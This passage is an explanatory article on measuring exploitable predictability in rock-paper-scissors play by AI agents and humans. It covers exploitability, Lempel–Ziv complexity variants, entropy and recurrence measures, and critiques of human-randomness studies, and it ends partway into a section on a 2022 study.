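# Testing AI Agents for Exploitable Patterns with the Randomness Measures of Rock-Paper-Scissors Research

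## What makes a player exploitably predictable?

In rock-paper-scissors, two players each choose one of three moves at the same time. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock; two equal moves tie. Researchers usually score a win as +1 point, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A single round gives the players little to think about, but over hundreds of rounds against the same opponent, each can search the history for habits and try to guess the next move.

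Psychologists record such long matches and measure how random people's moves are, often with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns in a sequence. AI agents can play the same matches. Some are language models, which generate text, and others use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The psychologists' measures might also reveal an AI agent that an opponent could beat systematically. To test this, researchers must first define the agent's losses, which are a different quantity from randomness, and then compare the two.

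### The game and its safe strategy

The payoffs to the player who picks the row are:

| | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper | Opponent plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A player can stick to one move or follow a mixed strategy, which chooses each move with a set probability. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) wrote that one set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first set has the highest possible expected payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. Game theorists now call such a strategy a best response. In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

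In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Against an opponent who does this, every move is equally likely to win, lose or tie, so neither player can gain by switching. The strategy is also safe because, as McCracken and Bowling (2004) point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, its expected payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does. Zero is the value of the game, the average result that each player can guarantee. This guarantee holds only if the probabilities are one third after every possible history, not just on average over the match.

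### Exploitability in points

Suppose an opponent knows a player's rule exactly. Write h for the history of the match so far and P(x | h) for the probability that the player chooses move x next. If the opponent answers with action a, the opponent's average gain in that round is

g(a, h) = P(the move that a beats | h) − P(the move that beats a | h)

The opponent picks the action with the largest gain. Exploitability is the average of that largest gain over histories, each counting in proportion to how often it occurs:

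E = Σₕ P(h) · maxₐ g(a, h)

The best response to a player who chooses Rock with probability 1/2 and Paper and Scissors with probability 1/4 each, regardless of history, is to play Paper every time. Paper beats Rock and loses to Scissors, so it gains an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 points a round, or about 250 points over a thousand rounds. Rock averages 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and Scissors averages 1/4 − 1/2 = −0.25.

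The three gains in that example add up to zero, as they always do, because each probability is added once and subtracted once. The largest gain therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only when all three gains are zero, which happens only when the three moves are equally likely. So if a player's moves are not equally likely after a history that actually occurs, the opponent can gain from it. This supports the claim by Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, that equal random play is the only guaranteed way to avoid exploitation.

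*Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) uses the same calculation to study people, under the name "expected win count differential". It groups histories into contexts, such as the player's previous move, and finds the best reply in each. Other papers' definitions differ mainly in how they count points. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), which studies poker-like games, defines exploitability as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) adds up the points over a match of 1,000 rounds, so its figures need dividing by 1,000 to get points per round.

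Average points show how exploitable a player is better than the rate of correct guesses does, because they also depend on how the player divides the remaining probability between the two less likely moves. Brockbank and Vul compare a player who chooses Rock 60% of the time, Paper 30% and Scissors 10% with one who chooses Rock 60%, Paper 10% and Scissors 30%. Someone who always guesses Rock is right 60% of the time against either player. But an opponent who always plays Paper averages 0.5 points a round against the first player and only 0.3 against the second, who plays Scissors more often and so beats Paper more often.

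The formula needs care when a player reacts to the opponent, because the opponent then partly determines which histories occur. Suppose a player always plays Paper after the opponent's Rock, and otherwise plays Rock with probability 0.4 and the other two moves with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who maximizes the expected gain in each round will keep playing Paper and earn an average of 0.1 a round. An opponent who plans ahead can alternate Rock, which earns nothing on average, with Scissors, which then always wins. This earns an average of 0.5 a round, which is the player's exploitability. A best response to this kind of player is therefore a plan over several rounds, and the histories in the formula are the ones that plan produces.

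Exploitability also measures a worst case, because it assumes an opponent who already knows the player's rule, whereas a real opponent has to infer it from the moves. Arai and colleagues had 298 people play 300 rounds each against a small learning program that predicted their next move from the last two rounds. The people finished 15.4 wins behind on average, or about 0.05 points a round. This is the program's actual profit, and it gives only a rough lower bound on what a perfectly informed opponent would have won. An opponent who plays the equilibrium, by contrast, breaks even on average against any player. Arai and colleagues mention an experiment in which macaques playing against computers that chose at random came to play the same move more than 90% of the time. This did not lower their expected score, so a good score against a random opponent is not evidence that a player is hard to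 exploit.

### Three ways to be exploitable

The simplest fault is favouring one move. Lanctot and colleagues built a benchmark from 43 old competition programs, one of which plays 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors. Always playing Rock against it earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round on average.

A player can use all three moves equally often and still depend on its own past moves. The standard example cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. It plays each move a third of the time, but an opponent who notices the cycle can win every round. Weaker patterns can be exploited too. Another program in the same collection never repeats its previous move and picks evenly between the other two. After Rock, it plays Paper or Scissors, so an opponent who plays Scissors either wins or ties. Responding this way throughout earns an average of 0.5 points a round and never loses a round.

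This kind of dependence hurts even a player who tries hard to be unpredictable. *On semi-restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Janson, 2024) analyses a match of 3n rounds in which one player must use each move exactly n times. The opponent can count the moves that player has left, and by the final round only one remains. Even with the best possible strategy, the restricted player loses about 1.466√n points on average, entirely because the move frequencies are too even. In a match of 300 rounds, that is roughly 15 points, or 0.05 a round. The fault is mild because the loss per round shrinks as the match gets longer.

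The remaining fault is choosing moves that depend on the opponent's earlier moves or on earlier outcomes. A player may always choose the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, or may repeat a move after a win and change it after a loss, a habit known as "win-stay, lose-shift". *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) proves that an exploiter who knows which bias it faces can beat strict versions of such habits without knowing the rules of the game or ever seeing a score. In a game with three moves, it wins every round from the fifth onward against a player who always chooses the move that would have beaten its last one. It wins every round from the ninth onward against a player who falls for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that whatever has not happened lately is "due", and who therefore prepares for the opponent's least-used move.

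Reacting to the opponent's moves and reacting to outcomes overlap heavily, because a player's own move and the outcome together reveal the opponent's move. Suppose a player who follows the rule "beat the opponent's last move" has just played Rock. If Rock won, the opponent played Scissors, and the rule calls for Rock again. If Rock tied, it calls for Paper, and if Rock lost to Paper, it calls for Scissors. An observer could also describe this as staying after a win, moving up after a tie (to the move that beats the player's last one), and moving down after a loss (to the move that the player's last one beats). *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016) found that people tended to move up after ties and down after losses. This pattern could reflect a reaction to losing or an attempt to beat the opponent's last move.

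Simple faults also show up in more complicated statistics. A player who favours Rock will tend to play it whatever they played before, so a table of moves by previous move will look patterned even though the previous move has no influence. Brockbank and Vul subtract what simpler patterns explain before they credit a player with a complex one. This distinction matters a lot to someone trying to repair an agent, though an opponent who mislabels the habit wins the same points from it.

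### AI agents as players

A language model generates its move as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains that each token is drawn at random from a probability distribution over the model's vocabulary, which a temperature setting can sharpen or flatten. A reinforcement-learning agent draws its move from a policy, which assigns each action a probability based on what the agent observes, such as both players' last moves. Both kinds of agent therefore have a distribution P(x | h) over moves given the history, so the definition of exploitability applies to them as it does to people. If that distribution puts all its weight on a single move after each history, an informed opponent wins every round, however complicated the rule that determines the move.

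An agent's habits can reach only as far back as the rounds it observes. An agent that sees only the last round has nine possible contexts, because each player has three moves. Each additional round multiplies that number by nine, and Lanctot and colleagues put the total for ten rounds at about 3.5 billion. A language model with the whole match in its prompt has even more. A few hundred rounds of play are too few to fill in the formula for every history, which is a large part of the appeal of summary measures of randomness.

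An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors badly will lose few people money, but Foster notes that users increasingly delegate decisions in which being predictable is costly. Random audits, for example, would deter much less tax evasion if taxpayers could work out who would be audited next. *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) discusses a model of competing stores whose only equilibrium has them randomising their prices, which Varian interprets as stores holding sales at random. If a store's pattern is guessable, rivals can undercut it and shoppers can wait for the next sale. The safe probabilities in such tasks depend on the other side's incentives and are seldom equal. Rock-paper-scissors is an unusually clean test by comparison, because everybody knows that the right probability for each move is one third.

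Language models add a problem of scale because, while a human player's quirks are that player's own, many users may hand their decisions to the same model. If the model's habits persist from one deployment to the next, Foster argues, an opponent could learn them by playing one copy and use them against the others.

### The price of exploiting someone else

Mixing the three moves equally protects a player from exploitation but gains no points on average. In the tournament of competition programs that McCracken and Bowling used for their experiments, the random player came 20th out of 25 because it tied with everybody on average, while stronger programs won points from weak ones. To gain points from a flawed opponent, a player has to deviate from equal mixing, and an opponent could exploit any such deviation.

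Always playing Paper against the player who favours Rock earns 0.25 points a round, but it loses a full point a round if that player switches to Scissors. The opponent may be adapting, or may have favoured Rock from the start to draw out Paper. McCracken and Bowling give the example of fictitious play, a classic learning method that tallies the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. An opponent who knows the method can keep the same tally, work out the next move and beat it.

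Some strategies earn more than others for the same risk. Against the same Rock-heavy player, playing the equilibrium two thirds of the time and Paper the other third earns about 0.083 points a round, with an exploitability of 1/3. Playing Rock one third of the time and Paper two thirds is equally exploitable but earns about 0.167. It earns more because the extra probability on Paper comes only from Scissors, the one move that loses to this opponent on average.

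Li and Huang find a much larger version of this effect in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. They compute a response assuming that the opponent follows an estimated model part of the time and plays freely otherwise. Against one strongly flawed opponent, the response that assumed the model was followed half the time gained 46% as much as the full best response and was 6% as exploitable. Responding to an opponent's habits also complicates any test of an agent's own moves. A long run of Paper could be a bad habit or a sensible answer to someone who keeps playing Rock, and an observer needs the opponent's moves to tell which.

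## How do Lempel–Ziv complexity and related tests work?

A few hundred rounds are too few to work out a player's exploitability directly, so researchers who study human randomness usually summarise the player's sequence of moves with a number. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv devised one such measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, which *A Survey on Complexity Measures of Pseudo-Random Sequences* (2024) describes as the rate at which new patterns emerge along a sequence. Cryptographers are interested in it because it reflects how well the sequence compresses. A player who keeps repeating old patterns gets a low count.

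There are several ways to do the counting, though, and they give different answers for the same moves.

### The 1976 and 1978 procedures

Lempel and Ziv published two procedures, now commonly called LZ76 (1976) and LZ78 (1978). Both scan the sequence from left to right and cut it into phrases. Each phrase is the shortest stretch that counts as new, but the two procedures differ in what "new" means.

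Under LZ76, as Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Typical Strings*, each step finds the longest match with anything earlier in the sequence and extends it by one symbol. Take twelve moves from the player who cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors: RPSRPSRPSRPS. The first R, P and S are all new, so each is a phrase. The fourth move, R, has occurred before, and so have RP and RPS. From there the procedure can go on copying from three places back, because the copy may run into the text it is producing. It reaches the end of the sequence without meeting anything new, and the unfinished stretch counts as the last phrase:

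R | P | S | RPSRPSRPS (4 phrases)

LZ78 keeps a dictionary of the phrases it has already cut, and a stretch is new if it is missing from that dictionary. R, P and S go in first. The next R is already there but RP is not, so RP becomes the fourth phrase, even though the sequence began with those two moves. SR and PS follow in the same way. Then RP is in the dictionary and RPS is not:

R | P | S | RP | SR | PS | RPS (7 phrases)

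The gap widens as the match goes on. After 300 moves of the same cycle, LZ76 still gives 4 phrases and LZ78 gives 41. For 300 Rocks in a row, the counts are 2 and 24. LZ78 cuts that sequence into R, RR, RRR and so on, and the lengths from 1 to 24 add up to 300. LZ78 needs many moves to compress even a trivial pattern well, since each phrase can be only one move longer than an earlier one.

LZ78 also reacts more strongly than LZ76 to small irregularities. Erturk and colleagues changed single symbols in binary strings of length 200 and measured how much the complexity changed on a scale from 0 to 200. In typical random-looking strings, the average change was 3.0 points for LZ78 and 2.5 for LZ76. When the sample gave equal weight to every level of complexity, the averages were 35 and 6.6. Most changes to simple strings raised the score. A player who follows a rigid routine with an occasional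 slip could therefore look much less patterned under LZ78, although an opponent who knows the routine would lose little from the slip.

### The variant that starts with a dictionary

Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments*, studied people's rock-paper-scissors moves with a program they call LZ78. The program they describe is a later variant, LZW (Lempel–Ziv–Welch), because its dictionary starts with all the single symbols. At each step, the program reads the longest stretch of moves that is already in the dictionary and writes down its code number. It then adds that stretch plus the next move to the dictionary as a new entry, and continues from that next move. The score is the number of codes written.

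Wong and colleagues illustrate this with ten moves, written as numbers: 3 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 2 3. The code for a single symbol is its own number, and new entries are numbered from 256.

| Moves read | Code written | New dictionary entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 256 = 3 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 257 = 2 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 258 = 1 2 |
| 2 1 | 257 | 259 = 2 1 2 |
| 2 1 2 | 259 | 260 = 2 1 2 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 261 = 2 3 |
| 3 | 3 | none |

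The result is seven codes. (The paper prints the fifth code as 269, which looks like a misprint for 259 and doesn't affect the count.) LZ76 cuts the same ten moves into five phrases, 3 | 2 | 1 | 212122 | 3, and LZ78 into six, 3 | 2 | 1 | 21 | 212 | 23. So the same sequence has a complexity of 5, 6 or 7 depending on the program. Scores from different variants can't be compared, and since the labels in papers are not always reliable, it is safest to check the source code. Nunes, Estevez-Rams and colleagues (2013) give a similar warning in *Properties of maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity strings*.

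### What counts as a high score?

Even within one variant, raw counts are hard to interpret because longer sequences contain more phrases. One correction is to divide the count by n/log₃(n), where n is the number of moves. Ziv proved that for LZ76, this ratio approaches the entropy rate, as a share of its maximum, when the sequence is very long. The entropy rate is the uncertainty that remains about the next move once all previous moves are known, so a random player's ratio should approach 1.

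For 300 moves, n/log₃(n) is about 58. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026) reports that people playing 300 moves against a computer that moved randomly reached counts of up to 84, or 145% of n/log₃(n). It also reports that a few sequences from matches between people scored higher.

Part of the trouble is that the theorem is about infinitely long sequences. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues, 2013) points out that n/log(n) is not an upper limit at any length researchers are likely to meet. The exact bound contains a correction term that shrinks so slowly that, for binary sequences, it falls to 0.1 only at a length of about 4 × 10⁵⁰. For 300 moves of rock-paper-scissors, the term is slightly above 1, so the bound sets no upper limit on the complexity.

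The choice of procedure probably explains the rest. By a rough calculation, a random sequence of 300 moves has about 60 phrases under LZ76 and a little over 80 under LZ78. The LZ78 count can't go above 89, because all the phrases except possibly the last must differ. The 3 single moves, 9 pairs and 27 triples use up 102 moves, and the other 198 make 49 phrases of four moves and an unfinished phrase of two. Kim and colleagues cite the 1976 procedure, but counts of 84 and above suggest that their program uses the 1978 one.

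Reference sequences avoid both problems. The researcher simulates random sequences of the same length, runs them through the same program as the player's moves, and compares. Wong and colleagues use 1,000 simulated sequences:

score = C(player) / mean of C(simulated 1), …, C(simulated 1,000)

A score near 1 means that the player's sequence compresses about as badly as a random one. If the simulated sequences average 80 codes and the player's has 76, the score is 76/80, or 0.95. The simulations also show how much random sequences vary. For 192 moves, the average length of the participants' sequences, the middle 95% of simulated scores ran from 0.973 to 1.027, so about one random player in twenty would fall outside that range by chance. With an average of 80 codes, the range is only about two codes either way, so the measure is fairly coarse at this length.

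Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) invert the ratio in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. They divide the compressed length of random sequences by that of the person's 150 choices, so a score above 1 indicates more pattern than chance, whereas on Wong and colleagues' scale it would indicate less.

### Entropy of moves and blocks

Lempel–Ziv procedures look for repeats of any length. Entropy measures require the researcher to choose the length first, which makes them easier to interpret. The simplest uses only the share of each move:

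H₁ = −Σₓ P(x) log₂ P(x)

H₁ is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, when all three moves are equally common. A player who chooses Rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each has an H₁ of 1.5 bits. H₁ only detects uneven move frequencies, so a player who cycles through the three moves still gets the full 1.585 bits.

Block entropy applies the same formula to blocks w of k consecutive moves, usually taken from a window that slides along one move at a time:

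Hₖ = −Σ_w P(w) log₂ P(w)

With pairs (k = 2), the maximum is 3.170 bits, because there are nine possible pairs. The cycling player uses only RP, PS and SR, so it gets 1.585. A player who never repeats a move and chooses evenly between the other two uses six pairs equally often, which gives 2.585.

Conditional entropy is closer to what an opponent cares about. It measures the uncertainty about the next move x once some history h is known, averaged over histories:

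H(X | h) = −Σₕ P(h) Σₓ P(x | h) log₂ P(x | h)

If the history is the player's own last k moves, conditional entropy equals Hₖ₊₁ − Hₖ. Given the last move, the cycling player then has a conditional entropy of 0, and the player who never repeats has 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit. The great advantage of conditional entropy is that the history can also include the opponent's moves or the outcomes, while the other measures in this section use only the player's own moves.

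Conditional entropy needs a lot of data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and the moves that follow a rare history look more predictable than they are. Two rounds of play, counting both players' moves, have 81 possible histories. If each occurred four times in a match of a little over 300 rounds, a perfectly random player would appear to have an average conditional entropy of about 1.13 bits instead of 1.585, because four moves can't split evenly three ways and often leave out one of the three options altogether. A history that occurs only once always seems to determine the next move completely. Tests that use long blocks also need a lot of data, since a sequence must have at least 247 moves to contain every possible block of five even once, and at least 734 for blocks of six.

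Even with 10,000 recorded cursor movements per person, Peng, Genewein and Braun (2014), in *Assessing randomness and complexity in human motion trajectories*, estimated conditional entropy directly only for histories of up to four movements. For the long-run limit, they used a normalised Lempel–Ziv count. The choice of measure may matter less when the differences are large, since in their data predictability, compressibility, approximate entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity all put the kinds of movement in the same order, from repeated patterns through drawn letters to attempts at random motion.

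For shorter sequences, the remedy is again to compute the same statistic on simulated random play of the same length.

### Runs, recurrence plots and test batteries

A run is an unbroken stretch of one move. The sequence RRRPPSPP has runs of 3, 2, 1 and 2, so its mean run length is 2. In general,

mean run length = number of moves / number of runs

If a player repeats the previous move with probability r, the mean run length in a long match is 1/(1 − r). Choosing independently among three equally likely moves gives r = 1/3 and a mean of 1.5. In Wong and colleagues' simulated sequences, the middle 95% of means lay between 1.363 and 1.658.

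Run length shows whether a player changes moves too often or too seldom, but not which move they change to. Suppose a player repeats a third of the time and otherwise always switches to the move that beats their last one. Their mean run length is 1.5, the same as for random play, yet an opponent who knows the pattern can rule out Scissors after Rock.

A recurrence plot compares every point in the sequence with every other. The researcher draws a square grid with the sequence along both sides, and puts a dot in row i and column j if moves i and j are the same. When a stretch of moves recurs later, its dots line up along a diagonal. Determinism is the share of dots that belong to such diagonals. In the notation of *Recurrence analysis of ant activity patterns*, where Rᵢⱼ is 1 for a dot and 0 otherwise, and P(l) is the number of diagonal lines of length l,

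DET = Σ l·P(l) / Σ Rᵢⱼ

The first sum starts from a minimum line length, and the second leaves out the main diagonal, where each move only matches itself. *A Time Series Approach to Random Number Generation* (Oomens, Maes and colleagues, 2015) sets the minimum at 2 for sequences of digits, so any repeated pair counts. With that minimum, random rock-paper-scissors moves have a determinism of about 0.56, because many pairs recur by chance, while the cycling player has a determinism of 1.

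Oomens and colleagues also shuffled their participants' sequences. Shuffling preserves how often each digit occurs but destroys the order, so a fall in determinism shows that the original order contained repeated patterns. A shuffled copy is a useful second reference for a player with a favourite move, because that player's determinism is higher than random even if there is no link between moves.

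The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in SP 800-22, its guidance on random number generators, which contains 15 tests that each check for a different departure from randomness, such as periodic patterns or too much compressibility. NIST wrote the tests for long streams of binary digits, so a researcher would have to recode rock-paper-scissors moves before using them, and a few hundred moves would make a very short sequence by comparison. Using many tests also raises the risk of false alarms. If 15 independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of random sequences, more than half of all random sequences will fail at least one. Passing every test also proves little because, as Kim and colleagues note, a pass on a finite sequence means only that the tests did not find particular kinds of non-randomness.

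The table shows which faults these measures detect. It gives long-run values for five players, each facing an opponent who chooses at random. Entropies are in bits.

| Player | Single-move entropy | Entropy given own last move | Entropy given opponent's last move | Mean run length | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Favours Rock (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
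| Cycles R, P, S | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 1 | 1 |
| Never repeats a move | 1.585 | 1 | 1.585 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Beats opponent's last move | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

The Rock-heavy player deviates only slightly on every measure, and a mean run length of 1.6 would fall inside the band for a random player over 192 moves. The last player matches the random one in every column except the one that uses the opponent's moves. Lempel–Ziv complexity would also fail to detect this fault, since the player's own sequence, taken alone, is random.

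### How well the measures recognise people

Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, compared the measures on human and random sequences. They asked 830 people to each produce 200 random digits from 1 to 9 by clicking on a grid in time with a metronome. They took another 830 sequences of the same length from atmospheric noise, a physical source of randomness. They then tested how accurately each measure, used alone, distinguished the human sequences from the random ones, where guessing would be right half the time.

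The compression measures did rather badly. Angelike and Musch put LZ76 and gzip, a common file-compression program that also builds on Lempel and Ziv's work, at about 60 to 70% correct, with LZ76 reaching 73% on the full sequences. Many of the alternatives passed 80 or 90%:

| Measure | What it captures | Correct on 200 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Phi index, blocks of 4 | whether a digit returns three places later as often as expected | 96% |
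| Median repetition gap | how long a digit typically takes to return | 94% |
| Coupon score | how long it takes for all nine digits to appear | 92% |
| Block entropy, best block size | whether some short blocks are more common than others | 89% |
| LZ76 | how many new phrases appear | 73% |
| Redundancy index | whether some digits are more common than others | 44% |

The measures at the top of the table all respond to people's tendency to work through the available digits before using one again. This tendency makes the next digit easier to guess, but a compression program relies on repeated strings, which the tendency doesn't require. Nine digits allow 729 possible triples, so a person can constantly avoid recent digits in a sequence of 200 without producing many exact repeats.

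Sequence length also changed the results. The redundancy index, a rescaled version of single-symbol entropy, was useless on the full sequences but right 78% of the time on the first 20 digits, because people began by using the digits too evenly. Block entropy, by contrast, was close to chance on 20 digits and needed 100 or more to work well. Angelike and Musch do not recommend compression algorithms as measures of randomness.

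That verdict may be too harsh for rock-paper-scissors. The participants chose among nine options, which leave far more room to avoid recent choices than three do. Rock-paper-scissors also has only 27 possible triples of moves, so repeated strings appear much sooner. And the participants were not playing a game or reacting to an opponent. Angelike and Musch measured how well each statistic distinguishes human sequences from random ones, and a statistic could do that very well by detecting a habit that an opponent could barely exploit. Still, their results are a good reason not to rely on Lempel–Ziv complexity alone.

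### When a score is too high

One of Angelike and Musch's best measures estimates the complexity of short blocks from how rarely small, randomly chosen computer programs produce them. A higher value is supposed to mean a more random block, but people unexpectedly scored higher than atmospheric noise. In a block of ten digits, the most "complex" arrangements use each of the nine digits about once. People produce similar blocks when they try to spread their choices evenly, while truly random blocks are usually less even.

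Lempel–Ziv complexity has a similar problem, and Nunes and colleagues describe a simple recipe that exploits it. To apply it to rock-paper-scissors, write down the three moves, then go through all the pairs in a fixed order: RR, RP, RS, PR, PP, PS, SR, SP, SS. Add a pair only if it would form a new LZ76 phrase. RR qualifies. RP doesn't, because the sequence already begins with it. RS, PR and PP qualify, the next three pairs have all occurred by then, and SS qualifies:

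R | P | S | RR | RS | PR | PP | SS

That makes 8 phrases in 13 moves, where n/log₃(n) is only 5.6. The recipe continues with triples, then blocks of four, and so on. Because it always adds a missing block, it produces sequences of maximal complexity, with more phrases than a typical random sequence of the same length. But an opponent who knew the recipe could predict every move.

Estevez-Rams and colleagues, who introduced these sequences, found that random binary strings scored lower than them on average at nearly all the lengths they tried, up to a million symbols. Nunes and colleagues flipped a random 6% of the symbols in such a sequence. The estimated entropy rate dropped to 0.89, so adding randomness lowered the score. The measure also can't detect hidden rules in ordinary-looking sequences. Estevez-Rams and colleagues could not distinguish the complexity of the binary digits of π, which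 anyone can calculate in advance, from that of random strings.

A person is unlikely to follow the recipe by accident, but milder forms of the same fault are plausible. A player who tries to use every pair and triple of moves equally often tends to produce new phrases faster than random play would. That player is also somewhat predictable, because an opponent can track which combinations are overdue. A test for exploitable patterns should therefore also treat scores above the random band as suspicious, which a two-sided band like Wong and colleagues' allows.

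Estevez-Rams and colleagues suggest dividing by the count for a maximal sequence instead of a random one, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. This often works well for estimating entropy rates, but it would be misleading in a test for exploitability, because a random player would score below 1 while a player following the rule for building the maximal sequence would score 1.

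## What have these tests found in human play?

People asked to make up random sequences usually change moves too often and leave out long runs. They are more random in a competitive game with feedback, but earlier studies had not directly compared their play with a computer's random numbers. Wong and colleagues recruited 153 students to make that comparison.

### More random during the game

Each student made 600 choices in three parts of 200. In the first and last parts, the students had no opponent and were told to produce a sequence of Rock, Paper and Scissors that was as random as possible. In the middle part, they played against a computer and tried to win points. They had to press a key within half a second of a signal, which left little time for planning.

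The middle part differed between three groups. The Unaware group played a program without being told that it looked for patterns in their earlier moves and results. The program estimated how likely each next move was given the history, and relied on the pattern least likely to have arisen by chance. The Aware group played the same program, but the experimenters told them that it would try to predict their moves and that they must be as random as possible to win. The Control group played a computer that mostly cycled through the three moves.

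On Wong and colleagues' complexity scale, where a typical random sequence scores 1, the Unaware and Aware groups rose by about 0.02 from the first part to the game and then fell by about 0.015 afterwards. The small gain that remained was not statistically significant. Most individuals showed the same pattern, with 35 of the 51 Unaware players and 25 of the 48 Aware players scoring highest during the game. (The paper gives the chance rate for this as 25%. For the highest of three scores it should be a third, but both results are still well above that.)

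Telling people to be random made no detectable difference. During the game, the Aware group's scores were close to the Unaware group's, and in a Bayesian test the data were about 3.6 times as likely if the groups were equally random as if they differed. This is fairly weak evidence that the instruction had no effect, but there is no sign of a large one. The students were also poor judges of their own randomness. Those who thought their last sequence was more random than their first were no more likely to be right.

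Players repeated moves more often during the game than before it, which brought their average run length closer to that of a random sequence. They kept this up after the game, but the complexity of their sequences fell back. They had apparently corrected the best-known human bias, repeating too rarely, while other patterns returned. Differences in run length explained only 29% of the variation in complexity during the game and 10% afterwards.

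It isn't clear whether competition or feedback made people more random, because the game provided both. Feedback alone may be enough. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) describes a 1986 experiment in which people repeatedly saw how their binary sequences scored on several measures of randomness. Eventually their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's on those measures. This shows that people can learn to pass particular tests, but an opponent may look for patterns those tests don't measure.

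### Were the players as random as a computer?

Wong and colleagues conclude that people's moves during the game were "statistically indistinguishable" from the output of a standard random number generator. The game scores make that hard to believe. Players started with 100 points, gaining one for each win and losing one for each loss. The Unaware group finished with 76 on average and the Aware group with 79, so they lost about 0.12 points a round. This is more than twice the rate at which people lost to the learning program Arai and colleagues used.

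Random players would have finished with about 100 points on average whatever the program did, and the average for a group of 50 would nearly always have been between 96 and 104. Only 7 of the 99 players beat the computer. A random player would have had a better than one-in-three chance. (The chance is less than a half because the computer also received a point whenever a player missed the signal or pressed the wrong key.)

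The comparison with the random generator has a statistical flaw. Wong and colleagues checked whether each group's mean fell inside the 95% band for random sequences, 0.973 to 1.027. But that band describes single sequences. When 50 random sequences are averaged, their high and low scores largely cancel out, so the band for the mean is narrower by a factor of √50:

1 ± 0.027/√50 ≈ 0.996 to 1.004

The main text shows the group means only in a plot, but the reported statistics can be used to estimate them. The means were above 0.973 during the game and below it in the other two parts. Scores fell by only about 0.015 after the game, so the average during the game must have been between 0.973 and roughly 0.99, which is outside the narrower band. On this measure, the players as a group were more patterned than a random generator, but only by 1 to 3%, or one or two codes per sequence. A single sequence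 with such a small shortfall could easily pass as random.

These averages also leave out 12 of the original 111 players in the two groups. Wong and colleagues excluded each of them for having at least one sequence with an outlying complexity score. Ten of the 12 were in the Unaware group. The researchers had expected more exclusions there because nobody had told those players how to beat the computer, which suggests that most of the outliers were unusually patterned. Removing outliers can be reasonable when comparing parts of the experiment, but it is harder to justify when measuring how random people are, because it removes people based on the score being measured. Including the excluded players would probably have lowered the means further.

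Such a small shortfall in complexity can go with a steady loss of points partly because an opponent doesn't need much of a pattern to win. Suppose that in every round the opponent knows that one move has a 41% chance and the other two have 29.5% each. The opponent can then win an average of about 0.12 points a round, although the player's entropy is still about 99% of the maximum.

The computer also used the results of earlier rounds, whereas the complexity score looks only at the player's own sequence. Wong and colleagues deliberately kept the score separate from the computer's pattern search, because judging people with the same kind of search they had just played against would have counted the same thing twice. The choice makes sense for their purposes, but the score misses some of the habits that may have lost the players points. The paper doesn't show how much of the loss came from those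 habits.

### When a pattern wins

In the Control condition, the computer played the next move in the cycle Rock, Paper, Scissors with 85% probability, and otherwise chose at random. Since a random choice could also land on the next move in the cycle, that move came up 90% of the time. A player who worked this out could stay one step ahead in the cycle and win about 0.85 points a round.

Of the 42 players, 31 beat this computer. Their average final score was 140, a gain of 0.2 points a round, or roughly a quarter of the available gain. The standard deviation was 51 points, so some players must have exploited the cycle much better than others. Most also produced repetitive sequences, as they had to to win, so Wong and colleagues left the Control group out when they set the limits for outlying scores.

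Low complexity here was a sign of good play. The Control group was the only one that made a profit, although its moves alone might suggest that it played worst. The same cycle would have lost badly against the pattern-seeking program.

### Five hundred shorter sequences

Komai, Kurokawa and Kim (2022), in *Human Randomness in the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, studied many more people but recorded much less play from each. They collected 50 consecutive games from each of 500 people and measured Lempel–Ziv complexity and determinism. They compared the human sequences with pseudorandom ones and with sequences they describe as AI-generated.

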